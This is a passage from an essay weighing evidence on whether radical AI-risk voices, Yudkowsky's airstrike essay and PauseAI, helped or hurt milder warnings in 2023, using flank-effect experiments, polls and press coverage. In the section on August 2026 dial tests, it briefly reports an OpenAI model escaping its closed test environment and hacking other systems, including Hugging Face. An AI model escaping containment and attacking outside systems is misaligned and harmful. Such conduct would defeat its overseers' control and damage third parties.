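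The figures also suggest that the blockade can explain only part of the change. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on average, and each additional point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, so even if the link is entirely causal, greater awareness explains only roughly a third of the total 0.06-point rise in support.

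As in the American experiments, the survey asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have made them look more different than they would in daily life. Berglund and colleagues conclude that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

They also describe how opponents can work against it. Grant Shapps, then the British energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also wanted to end new oil and gas licences. Participants in an experiment don't hear a minister say that the moderates and the radicals are the same people.

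### Effects on the cause itself

The extinction statement asked people to take a danger seriously, not to join or fund a particular organization, so it also matters whether radicals change support for a cause. The results on that question are even less consistent.

Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and colleagues studied 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of activists who held placards outside it. But among the British participants, the more extreme protest increased concern about climate change and the intention to act on it. Nylund found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement.

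In France, by contrast, extreme protests reduced both support for climate policies and willingness to join the movement. Matthew Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found something similar in the United States in 2020. In five of the six studies in *Activist's dilemma*, people who disliked extreme protests also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the American flank experiments, in which moderates gained support without harm to the cause, so differences between research teams cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

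Nylund thinks the climate cause may have an advantage because the problem is so widely recognized that people keep supporting action even when they dislike the activists. Extinction by AI was not as widely recognized in the spring of 2023. Someone who had first heard of it through an essay they found repellent had little reason to separate their view of the danger from their view of the essay's author.

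Most experiments have people read about invented protests, but *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* used real news. Clara Vandeweerdt's team randomly drew 100 articles from mainstream British coverage of disruptive environmental protests, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none.

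In the preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 percent from a baseline of 47 percent, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 percent from a baseline of 54 percent. Concern about climate change did not measurably change. This suggests that radicals can make people more willing to accept a policy but less willing to be seen campaigning for it. If the same happened with AI, Yudkowsky could have increased support for the pause letter's ideas while making some people reluctant to sign it.

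Coverage of a single protest can also have the opposite effect on support for a policy. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that people in another of Vandeweerdt's experiments became more likely to support building new motorways after seeing coverage of a Danish motorway blockade.

### An experiment on alarming messages about AI

The nearest experiment on AI did not test a radical flank. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI, automation and jobs. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. All of them could then support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, or none.

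The pessimistic statement warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share willing to sign at least one by about 3 points, from 45 percent in the control group.

The useful result for the question about 2023 is that people who had just read an alarming message about AI were not noticeably more or less inclined to sign the balanced petition. But a politician who worries about jobs is very different from Yudkowsky, and the participants did not read about two factions of one movement.

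The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and the statements no longer affected their views on policy. The extinction statement also came two months after Yudkowsky's essay. The effect of reading a short text once probably fades faster than the effect of an essay that people keep quoting, but anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's essay influenced how the public saw the extinction statement has to explain why the essay's effect lasted.

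### What the experiments predict for 2023

Yudkowsky combined a radical agenda with moderate tactics. In the American flank experiments, that combination produced slightly more support for the moderates than a moderate agenda with moderate tactics did, but in both cases the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the experiments predict that his essay had little effect on public support for the pause letter.

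The experiments give even less reason to expect an effect from PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues used peaceful marches and teach-ins as examples of moderate tactics, and both of their moderate groups held demonstrations. By that standard, the PauseAI protesters who handed out brownies outside DeepMind were not using radical tactics. PauseAI's demand was more radical than the pause letter's, but radical demands made no significant difference in the experiments.

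So neither the essay nor the protests of 2023 had the feature that produced the effect in the experiments. Even if they had, the effect on public opinion would have been hard to see. If one adult in ten had come across both the essay and the pause letter, and had reacted as strongly as the participants in the climate experiment, the average effect across all adults would have been 0.014 rather than 0.14. A pollster would need to question about 800 people before the essay and 800 after it to detect an effect of 0.14 reliably, and about 80,000 each time to detect one of 0.014.

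This also limits what ordinary polls can show. A poll that found no change after 29 March could still have missed a small flank effect. If a poll found a large jump in support for a pause, contrast with Yudkowsky was probably not the main cause.

If the essay helped either of the two milder texts, it was probably the letter. Some readers saw the letter and the essay together, as on Slashdot, under conditions close to those that favored contrast in the laboratory. The extinction statement came two months later, when assimilation was more likely, and it shared the essay's central claim.

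But the moderates in the experiments were milder than the moderates of 2023. Participants rated Global Warming Warning's agenda at only about 20 out of 100 for radicalism, and a group that teaches people about global warming can easily look reasonable. That was harder for the pause letter, which critics such as Andrew Ng already found extreme.

The experiments also tested only members of the public, whereas much of what happened to the two texts in 2023 depended on officials, executives and scientists. These people read proposals as part of their work, so they may pay more attention to an agenda than survey participants do.

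### Were the airstrikes a tactic?

This prediction depends on treating the airstrikes as part of Yudkowsky's agenda rather than as a tactic. Within a day of publication, he had to answer people who accused him of calling for violence, so some readers evidently saw the airstrikes as a tactic. If enough readers did, he belongs with the groups that used radical tactics.

Researchers have sometimes defined radical tactics broadly enough to include writing like Yudkowsky's. In the animal rights experiment, advocating violence against farmers was one of the radical tactics. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier paper on the activist's dilemma, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property.

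There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The animal rights activists advocated violence by private people against farmers, but they also blocked roads and threw entrails, so nobody can tell how much the advocacy contributed. Yudkowsky wanted the state to use force, and we normally treat that kind of demand as a policy, however brutal. For example, a columnist who wants to bring back the death penalty has an extreme agenda, but few people would call the columnist's tactics violent. Readers who finished Yudkowsky's essay could see that he was asking for something similar, but people who saw only the words "airstrike" and "datacenter" in a tweet might not have realized this.

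If many readers did see a violent tactic, the American experiments would predict a small gain for the pause letter, since throwing stones and bottles helped the moderates there. The British study of PlanetVeg would predict a larger gain. The French experiment would predict no gain, since damaging infrastructure did not help the moderates there.

A wider review of the research is less encouraging for Yudkowsky's allies. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found in 2025 that many studies report benefits for moderates, but they thought a negative effect was more likely when radicals use violence, because the backlash often reaches the moderates. Radicals do not have to be popular to help, but people must find their concerns understandable and not feel that they have crossed a moral boundary, such as by hurting someone. Yudkowsky was prepared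 to accept deaths in an airstrike and some risk of nuclear war. That goes much further over such a boundary than throwing bottles at cars, and no group in these experiments came close to it.

If Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes counts as a tactic, it is therefore more likely to have had a noticeable effect on moderate warnings, but it could have helped or harmed them. The risk of harm is greater than the American experiments alone would suggest.

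A researcher could test this directly by having people read one of four texts before the pause letter: an unrelated article, Yudkowsky's essay without the sentences on airstrikes and nuclear risk, the complete essay, or a report about activists sabotaging a data center. Comparing the two essay groups' opinions of the letter would show the effect of those sentences. If the complete essay changed opinions of the letter in the same way as the sabotage report, readers were probably treating a policy proposal as a violent act.

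## The case that the milder statements gained

The experiments give little reason to expect that Yudkowsky's essay or PauseAI's protests changed public opinion of the moderates, so anyone who thinks the radicals helped needs evidence from 2023 itself. For the radicals to have helped by contrast, people had to hear of them and compare them with the pause letter or the extinction statement. The milder text then had to look more reasonable than it would have alone, and its supporters had to gain something from that, such as public support or access to people in power. People heard of the essay quickly, but the later steps are much harder to confirm.

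### The question at the White House

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Doocy started with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered seriously, saying that the administration had addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the government's approach.

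Doocy then mentioned an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did she. Doocy said it sounded crazy, but asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a comprehensive process and added, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." After a few jokes, she thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

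Jean-Pierre laughed at the essay and treated the letter with respect, but nothing she said suggests that the essay made her friendlier to the letter by contrast. She gave her respectful answer before Doocy brought up the essay, though she may already have known about it, and she gave much the same answer afterward, using the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in all. Her remark about "their concerns" is ambiguous. She may have been steering the conversation back to the letter as the more respectable document, or she may have assumed that Yudkowsky had signed it.

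Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or mention airstrikes. The reporters laughed at the prediction that everyone would die, which is closer to the subject of the extinction statement than to that of the letter.

The exchange reached people who would not have read an essay about GPU clusters. Asher (2023) covered it for the Independent two days later in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presented it as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse".

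### Who compared the letter with the essay?

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* made the comparison more clearly than Doocy had. The article describes the letter's six-month pause, quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the letter understated the danger, and reports that he would "go further" with an indefinite worldwide moratorium. A reader could easily have concluded that six months was a modest request.

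Neither Fox News nor the two senators it quoted drew that conclusion. Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted AI to meet the same standards of ethics and privacy as other activities, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, planned a series of hearings. Neither mentioned Yudkowsky in the quoted remarks, and Rounds had spoken to Fox News on the day the essay came out, so he may not have seen it. Jean-Pierre had referred further questions to the National Security Council, which still had not commented more than a day later.

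Better evidence would be an editor, official or signer who supported the letter or the statement in 2023 because it asked for less than Yudkowsky did. Jean-Pierre and the senators did not reason that way in public. Politico and WIRED did roughly the opposite when they cited Musk, Hinton and other famous people to make PauseAI's protesters look less eccentric.

Pollsters presented the letter alongside opposing views. In one version of its question, YouGov told people that critics thought the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened valuable research. Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, also mentioned in its poll that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter. Respondents therefore saw the letter as the cautious end of the debate, and unless they already knew about Yudkowsky, they had no reason to think of it as a middle position.

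### Support for a six-month pause

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists the April polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities and the later polls in this table. The research group kept updating the list into January 2024. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the July poll, campaigns for caution about AI.

| Date in 2023 | Pollster and sample | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
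|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov, 20,810 adults | The letter and its signers' fears | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | The letter and its signers' fears | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | Only a six-month pause on some AI development | 57% | 22% |
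| Mid-April | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| 5 June | YouGov, 2,000 adults | A six-month pause on some AI development | 56% | 20% |
| 21 July | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 1,001 voters | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| 27 August | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | A six-month pause on some AI development | 58% | 19% |

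The pause that the letter called for was popular from the first of these polls, but we can infer little from this about Yudkowsky's effect on support. That poll came five days after his essay, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

When YouGov repeated its original wording a few days later, support was 8 points lower. That doesn't fit the idea that the essay was gradually winning people over to the letter. But it isn't good evidence of harm either, because the second poll included only citizens, put this wording to about 330 of them, and asked about human extinction before asking about the pause, instead of after.

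YouGov's results for April, June and August are easier to compare, and support barely moved, from 57 percent to 56 and then 58. Between the April and June polls, PauseAI held its first protests and the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. With samples of this size, chance could have hidden a change of up to about 6 points between those two polls, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

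YouGov came close to running the experiment that would have settled the question. In April it randomly assigned people to one of three wordings, and it could have added a fourth mentioning that one expert wanted an indefinite halt enforced by airstrikes. If YouGov had shown that wording to half of the 20,810 people in its first poll, it could have reliably detected a change of about 2 percentage points in support for the pause.

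### Fear of extinction

YouGov also asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In both April polls, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned, even though YouGov had changed the second poll after critics suggested that its earlier questions had primed people to be afraid. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the question again on 20 November, the figure was 43 percent. Concern had not risen over the months that included nearly all of PauseAI's 2023 protests, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

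More people expressed fear in other polls, which used a broader question. In May, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 Americans, and 61 percent agreed that AI could put humankind's future at risk, which Reason paraphrased as a threat to "the future of civilization". Civilization can collapse without everyone dying, so the difference between 46 and 61 percent does not mean that fear grew in those six weeks.

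The extinction statement was popular too. On 2 and 3 June, within days of its publication, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults, and an estimated 59 percent agreed while 26 percent disagreed. YouGov found 55 percent agreement on 5 June. Contrast with the essay could have contributed to this support, but so could the statement's famous signers or its mild wording. Agreeing is also easy, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, and does not commit anyone to a particular policy.

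Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry in both April and June, and the answers hardly changed. The share of respondents who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects fell from 27 to 24 percent. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, which is close enough to 50 percent that chance could explain the difference.

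### Questions from before and after the essay

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after 29 March, but none of these questions was about a pause. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited. In Britain, YouGov (2023) has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The other two questions in this table come from AI Impacts' list.

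| Question | Before the essay | After the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, July–August 2023 |
| Britons who name AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | 7%, February 2022 | 17%, about 15 months later |
| American voters who want a federal agency to regulate AI (Data for Progress) | 62%, 24 March 2023 | 62%, 9 September 2023 |
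| Americans who think AI text generation is good for society (YouGov) | 13%, January 2023 | 19%, May 2023 |

The surveys behind the first two results, which look promising for the radicals, were many months apart. The Data for Progress polls are better for judging the essay's effect because the first came five days before it. Support for an agency, one of the pause letter's demands, was the same in September, although the margins of error allow for a shift of about 4 points. Over the same period, people came to view AI that writes text slightly more favorably.

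Much of the rise in concern may have happened before the essay, which could reconcile these results. Pew's December survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people had not yet tried it. By 24 March, the public had seen four months of news about ChatGPT and ten days of news about GPT-4. This is only a plausible guess because the polls asked different questions, but it has some support. In a Monmouth University survey in January 2023, 55 percent of Americans were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, up from 44 percent in 2015.

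Comparing different polls could make the case look stronger than it is. Monmouth found 55 percent support for an AI regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in April. But Monmouth interviewed people by phone while Rethink Priorities used an online panel, and AI Impacts warns that such differences in method and wording can produce large differences in the answers. For example, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within roughly a century was 1 percent in one survey from 2023 and 15 percent in another.

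### Other causes of the alarm in 2023

Yudkowsky was competing for influence with several much bigger stories. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, two weeks before his essay, and the pause letter, which Musk signed, made headlines around the world. In May, Hinton left Google, Altman testified before the Senate, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

Any of these could have increased concern. YouGov's British report, for example, mentions ChatGPT and the extinction statement as reasons more people saw AI as a threat to human survival, but does not mention Yudkowsky. It also says Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to expect human extinction in their lifetime, so the change should not be exaggerated.

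People may also have taken the warnings more seriously once they had seen what chatbots could do. In YouGov's second April poll, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools fairly often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But younger people were far more concerned than older people and probably use the tools more, so age rather than experience may explain the difference.

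The letter and the statement may have been popular simply because people agreed with them. On 19 March, ten days before the essay, the pollster Public First found that only 24 percent of Americans thought banning new AI research was a good idea, while 48 percent thought it was a bad one. Thirty-three percent wanted to slow AI development, and 11 percent wanted to accelerate it. In September, AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Contrast with Yudkowsky's proposal would produce this preference for the middle option, but the public disliked a ban before he called for something like one in TIME.

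### Opinion in 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI since then. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same week, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were still much more worried about people using AI to hurt each other.

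The timing does not fit very well with the view, which some of Yudkowsky's admirers might hold, that his frankness led to this in the long run. If an essay had changed how people saw the moderates, we would expect the biggest change soon after publication, with the effect fading as people forgot the essay. Pew's measure of concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years after 2021, while people under 30 have kept growing more concerned. Fear of extinction had not risen by November 2023, and YouGov (2025) found it increasing again only after March 2025.

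The political divide in concern about AI is another problem for this case. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike in the American flank experiments, so a flank effect does not easily explain a rise on only one side. National politics is a more likely reason. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

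They also report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI are now calling for a slowdown. By 2026 Americans had heard warnings from many people they trusted more than a street protester, and they had three more years of experience with AI. We can't isolate the effect of Yudkowsky's essay or PauseAI by comparing this with a United States where the same things happened without them.

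Message tests from August 2026 suggest how much events can matter. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played scripts about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, liberals had found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives had not. For the August groups, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risk suddenly seemed plausible to them.

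The groups were small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so we shouldn't put a number on the effect. But if a warning from the head of an AI company didn't move conservatives, it is hard to believe that the contrast between radical and moderate warnings had won them over. Participants in the July groups also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so moderates may not have needed much help from radicals to make such policies acceptable.

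### Attention and new recruits

The best evidence that the essay helped the moderates concerns the attention it drew rather than any contrast with their views. A well-known blogger who would have left out the airstrike sentences still thought that many people had learned about the danger because of the essay and the letter, and he counted the question at the White House as a sign that boldness can pay off. The attention probably depended on how extreme Yudkowsky was. Doocy, who asked that question, read out the line "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he was unlikely to have quoted an essay that merely endorsed a six-month pause.

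It is less clear what the moderates gained. Doocy had already asked about the letter, so the essay gave the letter a few more minutes of airtime and drew some laughter. The public also showed little curiosity about the subject after the warnings of 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low after both the letter and the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. AI Impacts' overview from September 2023 reported that fewer than 1 percent of Americans considered AI the most important political issue.

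Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves, which would weaken both the essay and the extinction statement. The pause letter warned about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, so it had more to offer people who don't want to think about the end of the world. But a message that does poorly with the general public can still be very good at mobilizing a few people.

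A movement this small could gain a lot from a few committed newcomers, such as John Sherman, whom Yudkowsky's essay drew in, even if they were far too few to show up in any poll. But recruits help the moderates only if they work for them or support their proposals, and some of the people moved by Yudkowsky's argument wanted an indefinite halt instead. The essay could also recruit people without improving their opinion of the pause letter, which they may never have heard of.

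### Do radicals give moderates room?

Defenders of the radicals often argue more broadly that moderates can ask for more when someone else is asking for far too much. Elmore made this argument for PauseAI in 2023. A stronger version, from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that people worried about AI had done so little public campaigning that even "the most bland advocacy" could widen the Overton window. If so, PauseAI could help moderates while staying polite. One commenter in the thread agreed but was less enthusiastic about confrontation, guessing that the animal rights group PETA does more harm than good overall, even though radicals can plausibly help their allies in several ways.

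More support for a complete halt would be one sign that the Overton window had widened. Nobody seems to have repeated Public First's question about a ban, so any change is hard to measure. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which was roughly their view in March 2023.

Moderates might know whether radicals have made their work easier. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops safety measures for AI companies, described his experience in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025). He looks for cheap precautions that a company might adopt even if it cares little about safety, and tries to persuade companies to spend a bit more on them. He counts PauseAI and Yudkowsky's institute as radicals because they want costly restrictions.

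Shlegeris mainly argues that moderate work is good for a person's thinking, because moderates have to persuade company employees who know enough about AI to notice a bad argument, while radicals have to attract the attention of politicians and members of the public who know much less. He adds that most of his audience is already willing to listen and that he does not need alliances with activists. He never credits the radicals with making people willing to listen to him. They could have helped without his knowing, since a company that fears a ban might welcome a researcher with a cheap alternative and not explain why.

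He is also friendly toward the other camp. He is excited about many radical projects and attributes part of the difference in strategy to specialization. This fits a useful division of labor, but people can divide up work without making each other's jobs easier. By his definition, the pause letter was itself radical, since a six-month halt would have cost the companies a great deal. If company employees saw it that way, they had little reason to treat the letter as a reasonable alternative to Yudkowsky's shutdown call.

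Yudkowsky replied that people who want to be moderates end up believing whatever sounds moderate, and cited 2021 forecasts of AGI around 2050. Another commenter objected that a person can pursue a moderate strategy without holding moderate beliefs. Shlegeris does this, as he thinks AI companies are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". So do many signers of the extinction statement, who warned that AI might kill everyone and asked only that people make the danger a priority. Such people can gain from a comparison with Yudkowsky only if their audience judges them by what they ask for rather than what they believe.

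## The case that the milder statements were tainted

When Peter Doocy asked the White House whether everyone was going to die, the press corps laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. People who think the radicals did harm suspect that many officials and voters had the same reaction and extended it to anyone who warned about AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Reporters or opponents presented the radicals and the moderates as one camp.
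2. Their audiences believed them.
3. The moderates lost credibility that they would otherwise have kept.

The third premise matters most. Every movement has opponents who insult it, and an insult that nobody believes costs very little.

### Headlines about bombing

Several outlets put the essay's most startling proposal, airstrikes on rogue data centers, in their headlines. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics quoted it directly in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Futurism's headline survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023). The harshest was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept working on AI. He had written about airstrikes and accepting some risk of nuclear war, but he denied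 wanting nuclear strikes.

These headlines do not mention the pause letter, but the last two identify Yudkowsky only as an "expert" or a "theorist". Someone who scrolled past them learned that a specialist in AI wanted to bomb data centers, and might have remembered this when other specialists asked for a six-month pause.

People who read further could tell Yudkowsky's position from the letter's. Futurism explained why he had not signed the letter and ended by suggesting that his view "may be worth a listen". Vice described his essay as a reply to the letter.

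Vice called the idea that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop working on AI "asinine", and compared the fear of extinction to *The Terminator*. But it also argued that existing AI causes real harm, such as false arrests based on facial recognition, and that somebody must address it. A reader who agreed with Vice would still have wanted AI regulation but would have dismissed warnings about extinction. That would have hurt the extinction statement more than the pause letter, which also warned about propaganda and job losses.

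Mike Solana came closer to treating the letter and the essay as one thing. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, an issue of his technology newsletter Pirate Wires from about a week after the essay, he called the letter's supporters "vanilla doomers" and presented Yudkowsky as the one who finally filled "the doom gap". But he also mocked the letter for a reason unrelated to Yudkowsky's essay, calling it a "clown car crash" because pranksters had signed it as Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule.

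Solana also acknowledged that people who feared AI had historically avoided calls for violence. He was annoyed that industry leaders and other thoughtful people had not objected to this one. He ended by telling the doomers, "You're going to get someone killed." Even so, like the letter's signers, he wanted AI companies to be much more open about what they were building.

### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

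The best evidence for the first premise comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, a week after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) described a group of "true believers" who wanted "bizarre and extreme restrictions" ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war.

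His links show whom he meant. He linked to the New York Times report on the pause letter for the ban, to Yudkowsky's essay for the airstrikes, and to a blog post about "lunatics" for nuclear war. The letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs and stated explicitly that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. He nevertheless described it as a ban on AI development, in the same sentence as airstrikes.

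Andreessen then used the most radical proposal against everyone who warned about AI risk. He wrote that he would not normally question his opponents' motives, but would make an exception because their position was so extreme and "already calling for physical violence". He accused some of them of dramatizing the danger to make their own work look important and others of accepting money to spread fear. He also thought that concern about AI risk had become a cult that had drawn in "some actual industry experts" along with the fringe. Many signers of the extinction statement were such experts.

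This is a pure case of assimilation, similar to Grant Shapps's attempt to tie the Labour Party to Just Stop Oil. It also suggests that moderates can achieve only so much by distancing themselves from radicals, because a critic who benefits from conflating the two can ignore whatever the moderates say.

Most of Andreessen's argument did not depend on Yudkowsky, however. He believed that an AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that the heads of large AI companies welcomed regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. He also mentioned that the cult's donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed the previous November. That connection was an embarrassment for people who worried about AI, but it was unrelated to Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes.

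Andreessen had a reason to write his essay even without Yudkowsky. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports Andreessen's explanation that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Politicians had been listening to Altman and other company heads that spring, and Andreessen wanted the politicians to stop worrying. Yudkowsky probably did not cause the attack, but he gave Andreessen a justification for its nastiest part.

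At least one reader, the writer Alan Jacobs, objected in his annotations to Andreessen's essay that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen had treated one man's extreme position as the position of all the critics. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he was not defending his own side. Andreessen's claim was probably more persuasive to readers who already opposed regulation, and the moderates had little credibility to lose with them.

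### Critics who needed no radicals

To know how much the radicals cost the moderates, we also have to consider how much criticism the moderates would have received anyway. They received a great deal. On 30 March Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the objections to the pause letter into five kinds:

- the signers exaggerated what AI could do;
- a pause would not reduce the harm that AI was already causing;
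- companies in a race worth tens of billions of dollars would not stop making money;
- China and Russia would carry on;
- a government ban on a technology it did not understand would set a bad precedent.

None of the criticisms mentions Yudkowsky. Some critics could not have used his essay, because they spoke before TIME published it on the evening of 29 March. But this also means the main objections existed before anyone could have associated the letter with airstrikes.

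Critics also compared the signers' warnings to science fiction. In Meyer's article, the German technology critic Jürgen Geuter dismisses the signers as people who read too much of it. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quotes Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation saying that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Castro's group had already warned on 29 March that a pause would help China. According to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), the group had the backing of Cisco, eBay and Google.

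The best-known attack on the letter came from the political left. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, had warned about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted governments to address worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies, and they accused the Future of Life Institute of caring more about a distant future than about people alive today.

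They published this on 31 March, two days after the essay. Yudkowsky was about the most embarrassing ally of the letter that an opponent could have named, but they did not mention him. They also complained about the "positive media coverage" the letter had received. Since they wanted the letter to fail, this is fairly good evidence that the essay had not yet ruined the letter's reputation.

Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that DAIR reshared its response to the letter when the extinction statement came out. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, called the new statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the company heads were bluffing, like a man in a bar who shouts for his friends to hold him back. This accusation depends on who signed, since Yudkowsky had no product to advertise.

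The pause letter was also a more obvious comparison for reporters than the essay. *Popular Science* presented the statement as an echo of that letter, as did Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who called the statement "yet another warning".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful case against the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day. They accepted that a future AI might wipe out humanity, but did not think that reducing this risk was a global priority. They argued that people misusing AI would probably cause disasters long before an AI did so on its own, and that the company heads who had signed were in the best position to use AI to gather wealth and power. They added that pandemics and nuclear war were already pressing dangers, while AI that could kill everyone seemed to require a scientific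 advance that nobody could predict.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signers believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signers did not believe this, they said, they should give more weight to more urgent risks. Lazar and colleagues thought most signers did not believe it. They derived something like Yudkowsky's demand from the statement's premise, without mentioning him, and used it to argue that the statement made little sense.

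### When the radical looks more consistent

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI, raised a similar problem for the pause letter. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked its signers four questions:

1. Would their argument also have justified a pause on the printing press, the radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
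3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
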